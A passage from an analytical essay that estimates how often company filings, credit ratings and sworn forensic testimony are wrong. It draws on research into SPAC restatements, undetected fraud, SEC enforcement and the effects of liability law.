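The surge came from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs). A SPAC has no business of its own. It raises money from the public, then looks for a private company to buy. SPACs usually gave their early investors warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price, and most recorded these warrants as equity. In April 2021 SEC staff pointed out that common contract terms could prevent the warrants from counting as equity. Warrants with such terms generally belong among the company's liabilities, and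 changes in their value should pass through the income statement every quarter (Deloitte, 2023). Most SPACs then had to correct a similar mistake in how they recorded shares that investors could redeem for cash. More than 600 companies restated over warrants and more than 500 over redeemable shares.

These were real errors, and some were large enough to turn a reported profit into a loss. But they came from two misreadings of the accounting rules, repeated by hundreds of companies with nearly identical contracts. A researcher who checked 500 SPAC reports would therefore learn little more about the accuracy of company accounts than one who checked a handful. The earlier correction for clustering does not account for this similarity across documents, because it assumed that errors are alike only within a document.

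By 2025 only 13 restatements involved SPACs. Because the PCAOB's figure of 3% a year generally excludes the warrant corrections, it is a better guide to the long-run rate than the raw totals.

### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Restatements show only the errors that came to light. The collapse of Arthur Andersen helps with the rest, and it avoids the problem with ordinary changes of auditor, because Andersen's clients lost their auditor whether or not anything was wrong with their accounts. Dyck and colleagues followed 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 and 2,404 that it had not. They looked for misconduct that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003, and measured it in four ways. The totals and ratios they published imply these counts:

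| Misconduct exposed | Andersen's former clients | Other companies | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Alleged fraud exposed through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Alleged fraud in investor lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

In the first row, 4.9% divided by 14.4% is 0.34. The method assumes that no problems at Andersen's former clients went undetected under scrutiny, which is most plausible for errors that a new auditor would notice. The best estimate therefore pools the first two rows. It is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The fraud row contains only 21 cases, so most of the precision comes from the restatements.

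In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged fraud that later led to an investor lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies commit fraud each year, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%. However, the 0.33 rate comes from accounting cases, while the 3.4% covers investor lawsuits of all kinds. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 0.47 would give about 7%.

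Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they use "fraud" loosely. The 10% covers any alleged misconduct that could lead to a settlement of at least $3 million, and some of it involved no false figures. For example, when prosecutors charged the auction house Sotheby's with fixing prices, shareholders sued because the company hadn't disclosed that much of its revenue depended on the scheme. Sotheby's had broken no accounting rules, so its revenue figures would have passed a fact-check. In an earlier set of these shareholder lawsuits, 35% were about failures to disclose an underlying offense.

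The true fraud rate could be higher than 10% for two reasons. The scrutiny may have missed some fraud at Andersen's former clients, particularly since about a quarter of those that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. The Enron scandal also made auditors and regulators more alert, which would have raised detection at other companies and narrowed the gap between them and Andersen's former clients. On the other hand, nervous new auditors may have insisted on restating judgments that most accountants would have accepted. That would inflate the count at Andersen's former clients and make ordinary detection look worse than it was.

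As a check, Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, so Andersen's clients don't seem to have been unusually prone to trouble. Other methods also produce estimates at or above 10%. They cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs whose answers implied that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. One statistical model gave an estimate of 73% for the share of chief executives who manipulate their accounts, but that figure depends on a detection rate of only 6%.

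Detection also depends on whether anyone profits from it. The detection rate for investor lawsuits was 0.47 at large companies but 0.29 at smaller ones, probably because a small company can't pay enough to attract lawyers. Two companies under the same securities law can therefore have different liability exposure.

All of these figures cover a period mostly before executives had to certify their reports, and the study can't show whether certification reduced fraud.

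Dividing the PCAOB's 3% by the detection rate for restatements, 0.34, gives about 9%. That would mean that for every company that announces a Big R restatement, about two others should have but didn't. This is only an illustration, because the 3% covers Big R restatements at companies of all sizes over 20 years, while the 0.34 comes from large companies just after Enron and includes less serious restatements.

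PCAOB staff counted restatements in the year companies announced them, while Dyck and colleagues counted every year in which the accounts were wrong, an average of 2.8 years per restatement. This partly explains their estimate that 41% of large companies were misreporting in an average year, even excluding clerical errors. If Big R errors also last 2.8 years, about 8% of companies in any given year publish accounts they will later withdraw. Dividing by 0.34 raises this to 25%.

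### From companies to claims

These percentages don't measure the share of claims in annual reports that are false. A company that commits fraud still gives its correct address, and usually the correct number of employees, factories and shares. A company that never restates its accounts may make many false claims about its products.

A restatement can correct a small error. The clinical trials company Icon decided to restate its results for 2023, 2024 and part of 2025 after an investigation found that it had overstated its revenue. The overstatement was less than 2% in both 2023 and 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Icon says revenue accounting issues extended into 2025* (2026). A fact-checker who allowed a 5% margin would have marked Icon's revenue for both years as correct, but restatement statistics count Icon the same as a company that invented half its sales.

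Estimating the share of claims that are wrong from the share of companies with misstatements requires an assumption about how many claims a misstatement affects. Suppose an annual report contains 1,000 checkable claims and a typical misstatement makes 50 of them wrong, since an error in revenue also changes profit, tax and earnings per share.

| Share of companies | What the share measures | Implied claim error rate |
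|---|---|---|
| 3% | Big R restatements announced in a year | 0.15% |
| 9% | The same, divided by a detection rate of 0.34 | 0.44% |
| 41% | Large companies misreporting in an average year, 1998–2005 | 2% |

The lowest rate is far below the 1% to 2.6% estimated for newspaper stories, and the highest is about the same. The comparison favors filings, because sources reported even misspellings and small misquotations to researchers studying newspapers, while a restatement requires an error that matters to the accounts. The calculation also excludes any false claims in the unaudited prose. Restatement data are therefore compatible with filings being either much more accurate than newspapers or only slightly more so.

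### Why enforcement counts follow the regulator

The SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases announce cases against companies, executives and auditors. Researchers often use them as a list of serious misstatements, since the SEC has investigated each one. The SEC brought 83 such cases in 2023, 45 in fiscal year 2024 and 37 in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *What Public Companies Should Know as SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Actions*.

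These counts fell by more than half in two years, probably because the SEC brought fewer cases and not because companies misreported less. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* covers a wider set of cases, 56 in fiscal year 2025. The SEC brought 52 of them before its chair, Gary Gensler, left in January 2025, and only 4 in the following eight months. Most accounting cases concern conduct from years earlier, so a change in companies' behavior that January would not explain the drop.

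The SEC says the change was deliberate. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* quotes an SEC statement that the agency had refocused on fraud cases, which can take two years or more to produce results. Parker Poe adds that accounting cases are expensive to investigate, and that the SEC now pursues some misstatements as ordinary disclosure violations. The agency also saves effort by following criminal prosecutors. For example, its case against Joseph Sanberg, a founder of the financial company Aspiration Partners, appeared among the accounting releases after he had agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges.

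The number of enforcement cases depends heavily on how a case is defined. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted 10 new accounting cases in calendar year 2025, down 68% from 2024. It excluded follow-on proceedings, such as those that bar someone from the profession after a conviction, and cases against auditors that were unrelated to audit quality.

The decline continued in fiscal year 2026, when the SEC brought 16 cases of all kinds against public companies and their subsidiaries, the fewest since records began in fiscal year 2010 (Randall, 2026, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*). The median settlement fell from $4 million to $1 million. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, argues in the agency's announcement of its annual results (SEC, 2026) that case counts are not the most telling measure of enforcement. The count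 could also rise without any change in companies' behavior, because the agency has set up a specialized unit for accounting fraud (Umesh, 2026, *SEC forms enforcement unit to tackle accounting and auditing fraud*).

Weaker enforcement provides a test of whether liability deters lying. Under the simple model of when lying is worthwhile, a lower chance of punishment and a smaller penalty should lead to more lies, so annual reports for 2025 and 2026 should contain more misstatements than earlier ones. Nobody can check this yet, because misstatements often take years to surface. The fall in restatements in 2025 doesn't settle the question either, because many of those restatements corrected accounts from before enforcement weakened.

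The effect may also be modest, because investors can still sue and exposure costs a company much more than fines do. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a company loses 25% of its equity value when a fraud comes to light, almost entirely through damage to its reputation. If the SEC eases the audit rules at the same time, it will be hard to tell whether any extra errors came from weaker punishment or weaker checking.

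### What inspections of auditors show

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and reports how many had a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The latest results, published in August 2026, cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rate as 8% at the Big Four accounting firms, with 5% at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. The rate was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms.

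Smaller auditors tend to do worse. Thomson Reuters reported that the deficiency rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so all these rates probably overstate the share of all audits that have deficiencies.

A deficiency in an audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, just as a Wikipedia claim without a supporting source may still be true. Inspectors reviewed 312 audits at the six firms in 2025, and only one led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The firms' individual results imply that about 39 were deficient, so at least 38 deficient audits led to no restatement.

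The Center represents auditors and has an interest in this reassuring reading. Inspectors review the auditor's work but do not audit the company again, so they could easily miss an error the auditor missed. If the accounts behind those 38 audits were correct, careful bookkeeping or fear of lawsuits kept them accurate without much help from the audit. If some were wrong, restatements undercount errors. The inspection results are consistent with either possibility.

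The recent improvement is also hard to interpret. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 37% to 5% over those two years, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and that the chance of so large a drop through random variation was about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The calculation rules out luck in either year, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

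### The unaudited pages

Audited figures are easy to check in principle, but much of the prose around them is not. Annual reports contain a long section on risk factors, or things that might hurt the business. A typical entry warns that the company may face competition, lose key staff or suffer a cyberattack. Such sentences are true of nearly every company and remain true whatever happens. Companies can reuse them each year almost unchanged, so a large collection of annual reports contains the same warnings thousands of times.

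Liability encourages this boilerplate. Under the 1995 safe harbor, a company that attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast is much harder to sue if the forecast turns out wrong, and adding one more risk to the list rarely harms the company. In 2020 the SEC tried to limit the boilerplate by telling companies to move generic risks to the end of the section, under their own heading, and to add a summary if the section ran past 15 pages. But it can't easily make companies describe their risks specifically enough that the descriptions could be false.

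A warning can also mislead by presenting something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook learned in 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. For more than two years afterwards, its filings warned only that people might misuse such data. In 2019 it paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges over this, without admitting or denying them.

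Facebook's investors also sued, and a federal appeals court allowed part of their case to proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without ruling. Facebook had argued that readers understand a risk factor as a statement about the future that implies nothing about the past.

In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already broken into its systems twice. The Facebook and Unisys cases don't show how common this practice is, because the SEC and investors sue only over the examples they find, and usually only when the undisclosed event was serious.

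Facebook warned that someone could misuse its users' data when someone already had. Like Bronston's answers, the warning was literally true, so it would not count as an error in the claim error rate.

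## Company forecasts and credit ratings when liability changed

Listed companies in the United States all face much the same securities law, so we can't tell from their annual reports how they would write under less liability. Changes in the law offer a better test, though none has changed liability alone. The changes that came closest to doing so affected forecasts by companies new to the stock market, the accounts of companies in the western states, and credit ratings.

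### Two routes to the stock market

A private company usually joins the stock market through an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sells shares to the public for the first time. It can also merge with a SPAC, the type of blank-check company behind the surge in restatements in 2021. The merger gives the private company the SPAC's existing stock market listing and its investors' cash. The SPAC's shareholders vote on the deal, and any who dislike it can take their money back.

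Investors are unfamiliar with a newly public company whether it arrives through an IPO or a SPAC merger, but the law has treated its forecasts differently in the two cases. The 1995 safe harbor, which shields forecasts that carry suitable warnings unless the company knew they were false, covers mergers but not IPOs. Congress left little explanation for this, according to *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* (Rose, 2023). In 2021 John Coates, then a senior SEC official, suggested that courts should scrutinize a newly public company's forecasts more closely because insiders know far more about it than investors do. That reasoning applies equally to a company that goes public through a SPAC. Coates warned that the law might treat a SPAC merger as an IPO, but SPACs widely relied on the safe harbor anyway.

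The sponsors who set up a SPAC also have a strong motive for optimism. They typically receive a fifth of its shares, which become worthless if the SPAC doesn't complete a merger by its deadline, usually two years.

### How SPAC forecasts turned out

Yuchi Yao's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the carmaker Polestar as an example. When Polestar went public through a SPAC, it described its two existing models, as it would have in an IPO, and also gave target launch years for three more. Two of those targets proved too optimistic.

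*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, by Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, examined two decades of SPAC mergers. In 80% of them, the company gave at least one financial projection, and the average projection extended nearly four years ahead. Companies met 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check, and the share was lower for longer-range forecasts.

Honest forecasts that were as likely to be too high as too low would be met only about half the time, so the 35% that were met should be compared with 50%. The gap is clear evidence of optimism, but it doesn't mean that the other 65% were lies. The growth rates also suggest optimism. On average, the SPAC companies projected revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently held IPOs actually grew by 41%. Over four years, $10 million of revenue would become $218 million at the first rate and $40 million at the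 second.

Dambra, Even-Tov and George reached similar conclusions from 142 mergers, over 90% of which came with a forecast, in *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* The published version of their study, Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, covers 480 mergers. In the first financial year after the merger, forecast revenue exceeded actual revenue by 119% on average but by only 5% at the median company. A minority of very bad forecasts produced most of the average. They came mainly from young companies with almost no sales, as the results by forecast growth suggest:

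| Companies, by forecast growth | Average forecast growth per year | Average excess of forecast over actual revenue | Share facing a class action over misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8% | 26% | 9% |
| Second quarter | 24% | 25% | 8% |
| Third quarter | 57% | 44% | 21% |
| Highest quarter | 197% | 387% | 28% |

The last column covers class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many investors at once. More than a quarter of the boldest forecasters were sued, so the safe harbor did not give SPACs immunity. But investors also tend to sue when a share price collapses, and these companies' shares did especially badly. Dambra and colleagues warn that companies with bold forecasts differed from the others in age and revenue, so the forecasts themselves may not have caused the lawsuits.

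### Optimism or silence

Companies that hold IPOs don't have the safe harbor's protection, and they almost never publish forecasts. There is therefore no IPO error rate to compare with the 35% for the SPACs' optimistic forecasts.

Companies in other countries more often publish forecasts with an IPO, and evidence from those countries suggests that optimism doesn't depend on the American safe harbor. Blankespoor and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies in 11 countries, most of which found that such forecasts were too optimistic. They also followed the SPAC companies after their mergers. Only 38% gave investors any guidance in the following year, with an average horizon of about seven months. The safe harbor still protected these companies, since it also covers listed companies, but they no longer needed to win a shareholder vote.

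Rose argues that critics who call SPAC forecasts *regulatory arbitrage* (choosing a legal form to escape a rule) oversimplify, because they assume that the rule for IPOs mainly deters dishonest forecasts. Honest forecasts often fail too, and a company that could be sued over any failure will keep quiet whether it is honest or not. Congress created the safe harbor to overcome this reluctance. The SEC had once banned forecasts from company filings because it feared that naive investors would take them too seriously, but it began to encourage them in the 1970s after other investors said they wanted them.

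Rose thinks the better justification for excluding IPOs from the safe harbor is that informed traders have not yet set a fair price for the shares, so a naive buyer who believes a rosy forecast may badly overpay. Buyers of SPAC shares also lack the protection of a fair market price. However, federal rules and state corporate law together require a SPAC to share the target company's projections with the shareholders who vote on the merger. SPACs would therefore still share forecasts if they lost the safe harbor, whereas IPO companies without it do not. Losing it might make SPACs' forecasts more careful or discourage some mergers.

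If Rose is right, SPACs and IPOs differ in their duty to publish forecasts as well as in their liability for them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of liability. Listed companies before and after 1995 make a better comparison, because they could give forecasts in both periods. The new law led more of them to do so. But earlier research, as summarized in *Private Enforcement of Securities Laws and Financial Reporting Choices* (Hopkins, 2012), suggests that the threat of lawsuits doesn't affect the accuracy of such forecasts. These forecasts are also unusually easy to check, since the actual results come out within months, which may keep companies honest regardless of the law.

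### The SEC's 2024 rule

In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that make it harder for SPACs to rely on the safe harbor. Yao points out that the change also affects which companies choose a SPAC, an IPO or neither, so comparing forecasts from before and after it would not show by itself whether liability improves them. If the most speculative companies stay private, the average forecast will become more accurate without any company becoming more careful.

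Yao instead built a model of how companies go public and simulated a world in which SPAC mergers carry the same liability for forecasts as IPOs. Among 6,592 large private companies, the change would stop 115 weak mergers that depended on naive investors' enthusiasm, saving those investors about $50 million per merger, or $5.75 billion in total. It would also make it harder for many sounder companies to raise money, reducing the total value of the private companies by $9.8 billion. The net cost would be about $4 billion.

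These figures are approximate. Yao's average loss of $1.64 million per company would come to $10.8 billion across all 6,592 companies, more than the stated total, so that total may cover fewer companies. The saving excludes any gains that naive investors made on good mergers. The larger uncertainty is whether companies would stop publishing forecasts, as they do in IPOs, or continue because the law requires them to, as Rose expected. If they continue, they would lose less than Yao's model predicts.

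### A court ruling that made companies harder to sue

A cleaner experiment began on July 2, 1999, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled in a lawsuit against the computer maker Silicon Graphics. The 1995 law that created the safe harbor also requires investors who allege fraud to present facts that strongly suggest a guilty state of mind before they can demand the company's internal documents. The court held that these facts must point to "deliberate recklessness", a stricter standard than any other circuit's. A lawyer for the investors told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that outsiders would now struggle to plead fraud with the information they typically have.

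The ruling reduced the threat of lawsuits without changing the SEC, the accounting rules or the audit requirement. It mainly affected companies headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, because more than 85% of these class actions end up in the company's home district. A software company in San Jose gained protection that a similar one in Boston did not. The decision surprised lawyers, since the Ninth Circuit had been one of the easiest places to bring such a case. Afterwards the number of class actions fell by 50% more there than elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019).

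There were good reasons to expect that managers wouldn't react. Companies and their insurers pay almost all the cost of these lawsuits, and individual executives and directors contribute about 0.4% of settlements. In the simple model of when lying is worthwhile, only the penalty the liar expects to bear personally counts.

*Do Securities Class Actions Deter Misreporting?* (Hopkins, 2018) found that restatements increased at companies affected by the ruling relative to other companies. The increase was concentrated among the companies most likely to face well-founded lawsuits, where a deterrent should matter most. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unaffected companies from the change at affected ones. For example, if the restatement rate rose from 2% to 5% in California and from 2% to 4% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ruling would be one percentage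 point.

The study's 2012 draft, which may differ from the published analysis, counted a restatement only if the company mentioned fraud, the SEC investigated, or investors sued. Because lawsuits became rarer in the Ninth Circuit, this definition would tend to hide an increase in restatements there. The draft put the increase at nearly 3% among large companies in industries that investors often sued, such as software and biotechnology. But before any adjustment, the share of accounts later restated roughly doubled both inside and outside the Ninth Circuit. The effect appears only after adjusting for companies' size, growth, debt and other features.

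The timing is also a problem because the study compares the years around 1999 in a region that includes Silicon Valley, so it spans the peak of the internet boom and the start of the crash. Comparing technology companies with each other reduces this problem, but Californian companies may have been more tempted by the boom than others. The ruling also prompted the San Francisco Chronicle to run a five-part series on corporate fraud in Silicon Valley, and such attention could have raised the detection rate there.

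Fewer lawsuits could instead have left a larger share of false accounts undetected, since lawsuits expose them. In that case, misreporting rose by more than the restatements suggest. *The Impact of Litigation Risk* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance, identifies undetected cases as a general weakness of research on class actions.

Other researchers disagree about the effect of the ruling. Brogaard, Le and colleagues (2020) found that it did not lead to excessive manipulation of earnings. Chen et al. (2022) linked the threat of lawsuits to more conservative accounting, in which companies record bad news sooner than good news. Both findings could be true if the ruling made most companies less cautious but led only a few to break the rules.

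Hopkins's draft contains evidence for this. Hopkins used the growth in customers' unpaid bills to estimate how much revenue companies were recording early. Before the ruling, the Ninth Circuit companies with the highest risk of lawsuits recorded unusually little revenue early. Afterwards they recorded about as much early as similar companies elsewhere, an average increase equal to 3.7% of a quarter's revenue.

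It is hard to say whether these companies' accounts became less accurate. The earlier figures may have been correct and the later ones inflated, or the earlier ones may have been too low. Hopkins favors the first explanation because share prices began to react about 30% less to surprises in the companies' revenue, as if investors trusted the figures less. That result mostly disappeared when the comparison covered less than four years.

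### When lawsuits encourage companies to speak

Ninth Circuit companies published fewer forecasts after a ruling made lawsuits harder to bring. The American Accounting Association describes a study in which Joel Houston and three colleagues matched 467 of these companies with 467 similar ones elsewhere. Before the ruling, both groups issued forecasts equally often. Three years later, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5.

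The difference shrank after a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the standard more uniform across the country, which is good evidence that the law caused the difference. Companies registered in Nevada also became less likely to issue forecasts after the state reduced their legal risk in 2001.

The probable explanation is that investors can sue a company for disclosing bad news too late. A company that expects poor results can protect itself by forecasting them, but it has less reason to do so when lawsuits become less likely. The safe harbor increased forecasts because it reduced the risk of making one, while the Ninth Circuit's ruling also reduced the risk of staying quiet.

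The type of lawsuit matters too. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, studied state laws that made it harder to bring derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's managers or directors on its behalf. Companies then issued more forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results. So more liability doesn't reliably lead companies to say more or less.

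Liability also changes how companies word their disclosures. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2007) found that companies add cautionary language when the risk of lawsuits rises but don't remove it when the risk falls. If this is generally true, the warnings in annual reports partly reflect legal threats that have since faded. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2021) found that the risk of lawsuits also makes financial disclosures harder to read.

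### Caution is not accuracy

Credit ratings show most clearly how liability can make statements more cautious without making them more accurate. A rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Bonds with good grades are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk. The main agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and borrowers usually pay them. The agencies gave high grades to many mortgage-based securities that defaulted in 2007 and 2008. In July 2010 Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which increased the agencies' liability for inaccurate ratings.

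Agencies had defended their ratings in court as opinions protected by the First Amendment. An investor had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under the new law, it is enough that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The act also removed ratings from the safe harbor for forward-looking statements.

In practice the threat is one-sided. Investors may sue over a bond that had a good grade and defaulted, but hardly anyone sues over a junk bond that is repaid. Suppose an agency believes that a bond will default with probability p. A good grade costs the agency L if the bond defaults, and a junk grade costs it C, perhaps a lost client, if the bond survives. The junk grade is the cheaper choice when

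p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the agency rates a bond as junk when its chance of default is above 10%. If a new law doubles L, the threshold drops to about 5.3%. Now take 1,000 bonds, of which 100 have a 20% chance of default, 100 have a 7% chance and 800 have a 0.5% chance. On average the agency's record changes like this:

| Threshold for a junk rating | Bonds rated junk | Junk bonds that default | False warnings | Defaults without a warning |
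|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 11 |
| 5.3% | 200 | 27 | 173 | 4 |

The agency has learned nothing new about any bond. It misses fewer defaults, which some investors will welcome, but it gives more than twice as many false warnings. A junk rating is also less informative, because 13.5% of junk bonds now default instead of 20%. To become more accurate, the agency would have to get better at predicting which bonds will default.

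### Ratings after Dodd-Frank

Real ratings changed much as this model predicts. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from before July 2010 with those from the following two years. Holding other factors constant, the odds of a junk rating rose by 19%. The odds of a false warning, defined as a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, rose by 84%.

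Investors also paid less attention to downgrades. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Bond prices reacted to upgrades as they had before, which fits the idea that investors were discounting only the low ratings that agencies now had a reason to give.

The false-warning result is the weakest of these. Most junk bonds survive any particular year, so an agency that lowers its ratings will almost automatically issue more "false warnings". Even a junk rating on a bond that defaults after 18 months counts as false. The price reactions are better evidence because they don't depend on how a false warning is defined.

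The economy was recovering from a deep recession at the same time, but the results remained after Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic growth and companies' finances. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition there and had more future profit to lose from a damaged reputation.

That pattern suggests the agencies were protecting their reputations, but it doesn't show that lawsuits were the threat. The financial crisis had embarrassed all the agencies, and they might have become stricter without any new law. Dodd-Frank also brought annual SEC reviews and the possibility of an agency losing its official registration. And because the act covered the whole industry at once, there are no unaffected agencies to compare them with.

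The act may also have made it harder for agencies to check what companies told them. Until 2010, agencies were exempt from Regulation FD, an SEC rule against sharing important information with selected outsiders, so companies could show them confidential figures. Dodd-Frank removed the exemption. A study of ratings from 2006 to 2014, described in Oxford Business Law Blog's *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017), found that downgrades became more likely to follow companies' earnings announcements. The researchers argue in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) that agencies were receiving less bad news in private and so downgrading later.

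If so, investors may have reacted less to downgrades because they had already read the bad news, regardless of how much the agencies feared lawsuits. The agencies said the change would make little difference to their access. Still, Dodd-Frank may have increased liability while weakening verification, and the price reactions can't separate the two effects.

By contrast, rating agencies issued more timely downgrades and more accurate ratings after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to research that Dimitrov and colleagues cite. The agencies still had their free-speech defense then, so public criticism and the threat of regulation may have improved ratings without the legal exposure that Dodd-Frank later added.

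Later studies of Dodd-Frank had mixed results. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, found that the act's effect on how informative ratings are to investors depends on the asset's complexity, so an average for all bonds may be misleading. Huang, Svec and Wu (2019), in *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings*, found that when a company had ratings from three agencies, the third rating moved prices much less after the act than before.

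Excessive caution by rating agencies can also hurt the companies they rate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the act, compared with similar unrated companies. The low-rated companies had the most to lose from a further downgrade, deserved or not.

The agencies' reaction to another part of the act is easier to attribute to liability. That part made them liable under Section 11, which requires no proof of intent, for ratings that appear with their consent in a registration statement. The agencies refused consent. New issues of asset-backed securities stopped, and the SEC suspended the requirement to include ratings in the registration statements for those securities. It left the rule in place for corporate bonds, and the agencies kept their ratings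 out of those registration statements.

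## Sworn testimony and experiments with oaths

Rating agencies could escape their new liability by withholding their ratings, but witnesses rarely have that choice, because a subpoena compels them to answer questions under oath, and they can be prosecuted for perjury if they lie. If the threat of punishment makes people accurate, sworn testimony should be among the most accurate speech. Researchers can seldom check whether it is, since most trials end without independent proof of what happened. One large exception is a review of sworn testimony given by hair examiners from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which found at least one unsupported statement in nearly every transcript.

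### An audit of the FBI's hair examiners

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, examiners used a microscope to compare hairs from a crime scene with perhaps 50 hairs from a suspect. They looked at more than 20 features, such as pigment, and decided whether the hairs were "consistent". Nobody knew how many other people's hair would have passed the same test. Specialists had therefore long agreed that an examiner could say a hair might have come from the suspect but not that it did, according to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023).

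Between 2009 and 2012, courts cleared three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old cases with the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The four organizations first wrote down what the science could support, and the FBI tested the scoring on 12 transcripts. According to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the FBI and the two outside groups then reviewed cases independently and discussed any differences.

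The FBI had more than 21,000 cases that involved hair comparison. The reviewers kept those in which an examiner had linked a hair to the crime, the link mattered to the case, a court had convicted the defendant, and nobody had tested the hair's DNA. They excluded analyses done after 1999. That left about 3,000 cases, and the reviewers read the examiner's testimony when they could find a transcript.

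*FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (Innocence Project, 2015) reports that by March 2015 reviewers had read testimony against defendants in 268 trials and found erroneous statements in 257 (96%). Of the 28 FBI examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in a laboratory report. Courts had sentenced the defendants to death in at least 35 of the trials, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those. States had already executed nine of the defendants. A 2018 update covered 484 transcripts and found errors in 450 (93%).

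The reviewers looked for three kinds of overstatement, which Wisconsin Watch explains roughly as follows:

| What the examiner did | Why the science did not support it |
|---|---|
| Stated or implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else | Without a DNA test, a hair cannot identify one person |
| Gave a probability that the hair was the defendant's, or called a chance match rare | Nobody knew how many people have hair that looks the same |
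| Cited the number of hairs or cases examined as evidence that the match was right | Nobody can memorize every hair, and a long career does not show how many people share its features |

The FBI has never published how common each kind was. It also has not released the transcripts or case names, so outside researchers can't repeat the scoring.

### What the 96% measures

Like the figures from the newspaper surveys, the headline figure is the share of documents that contain an error, not the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose an examiner makes 100 checkable claims at each trial, and each claim has an independent 2.6% chance of being wrong. Then about 93% of transcripts (1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰) will contain at least one error, the same share as in the 2018 update. An error rate of 2.6% per claim is no higher than the top of the range estimated for newspaper stories.

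The figure of 100 claims is a guess, and the calculation treats all claims as equally important. These errors concerned how strongly the hair pointed to the defendant, which was what the jury most needed to know from the examiner. An examiner who gets the dates, job titles and laboratory procedures right but overstates the match makes few errors per claim and can still help convict an innocent person.

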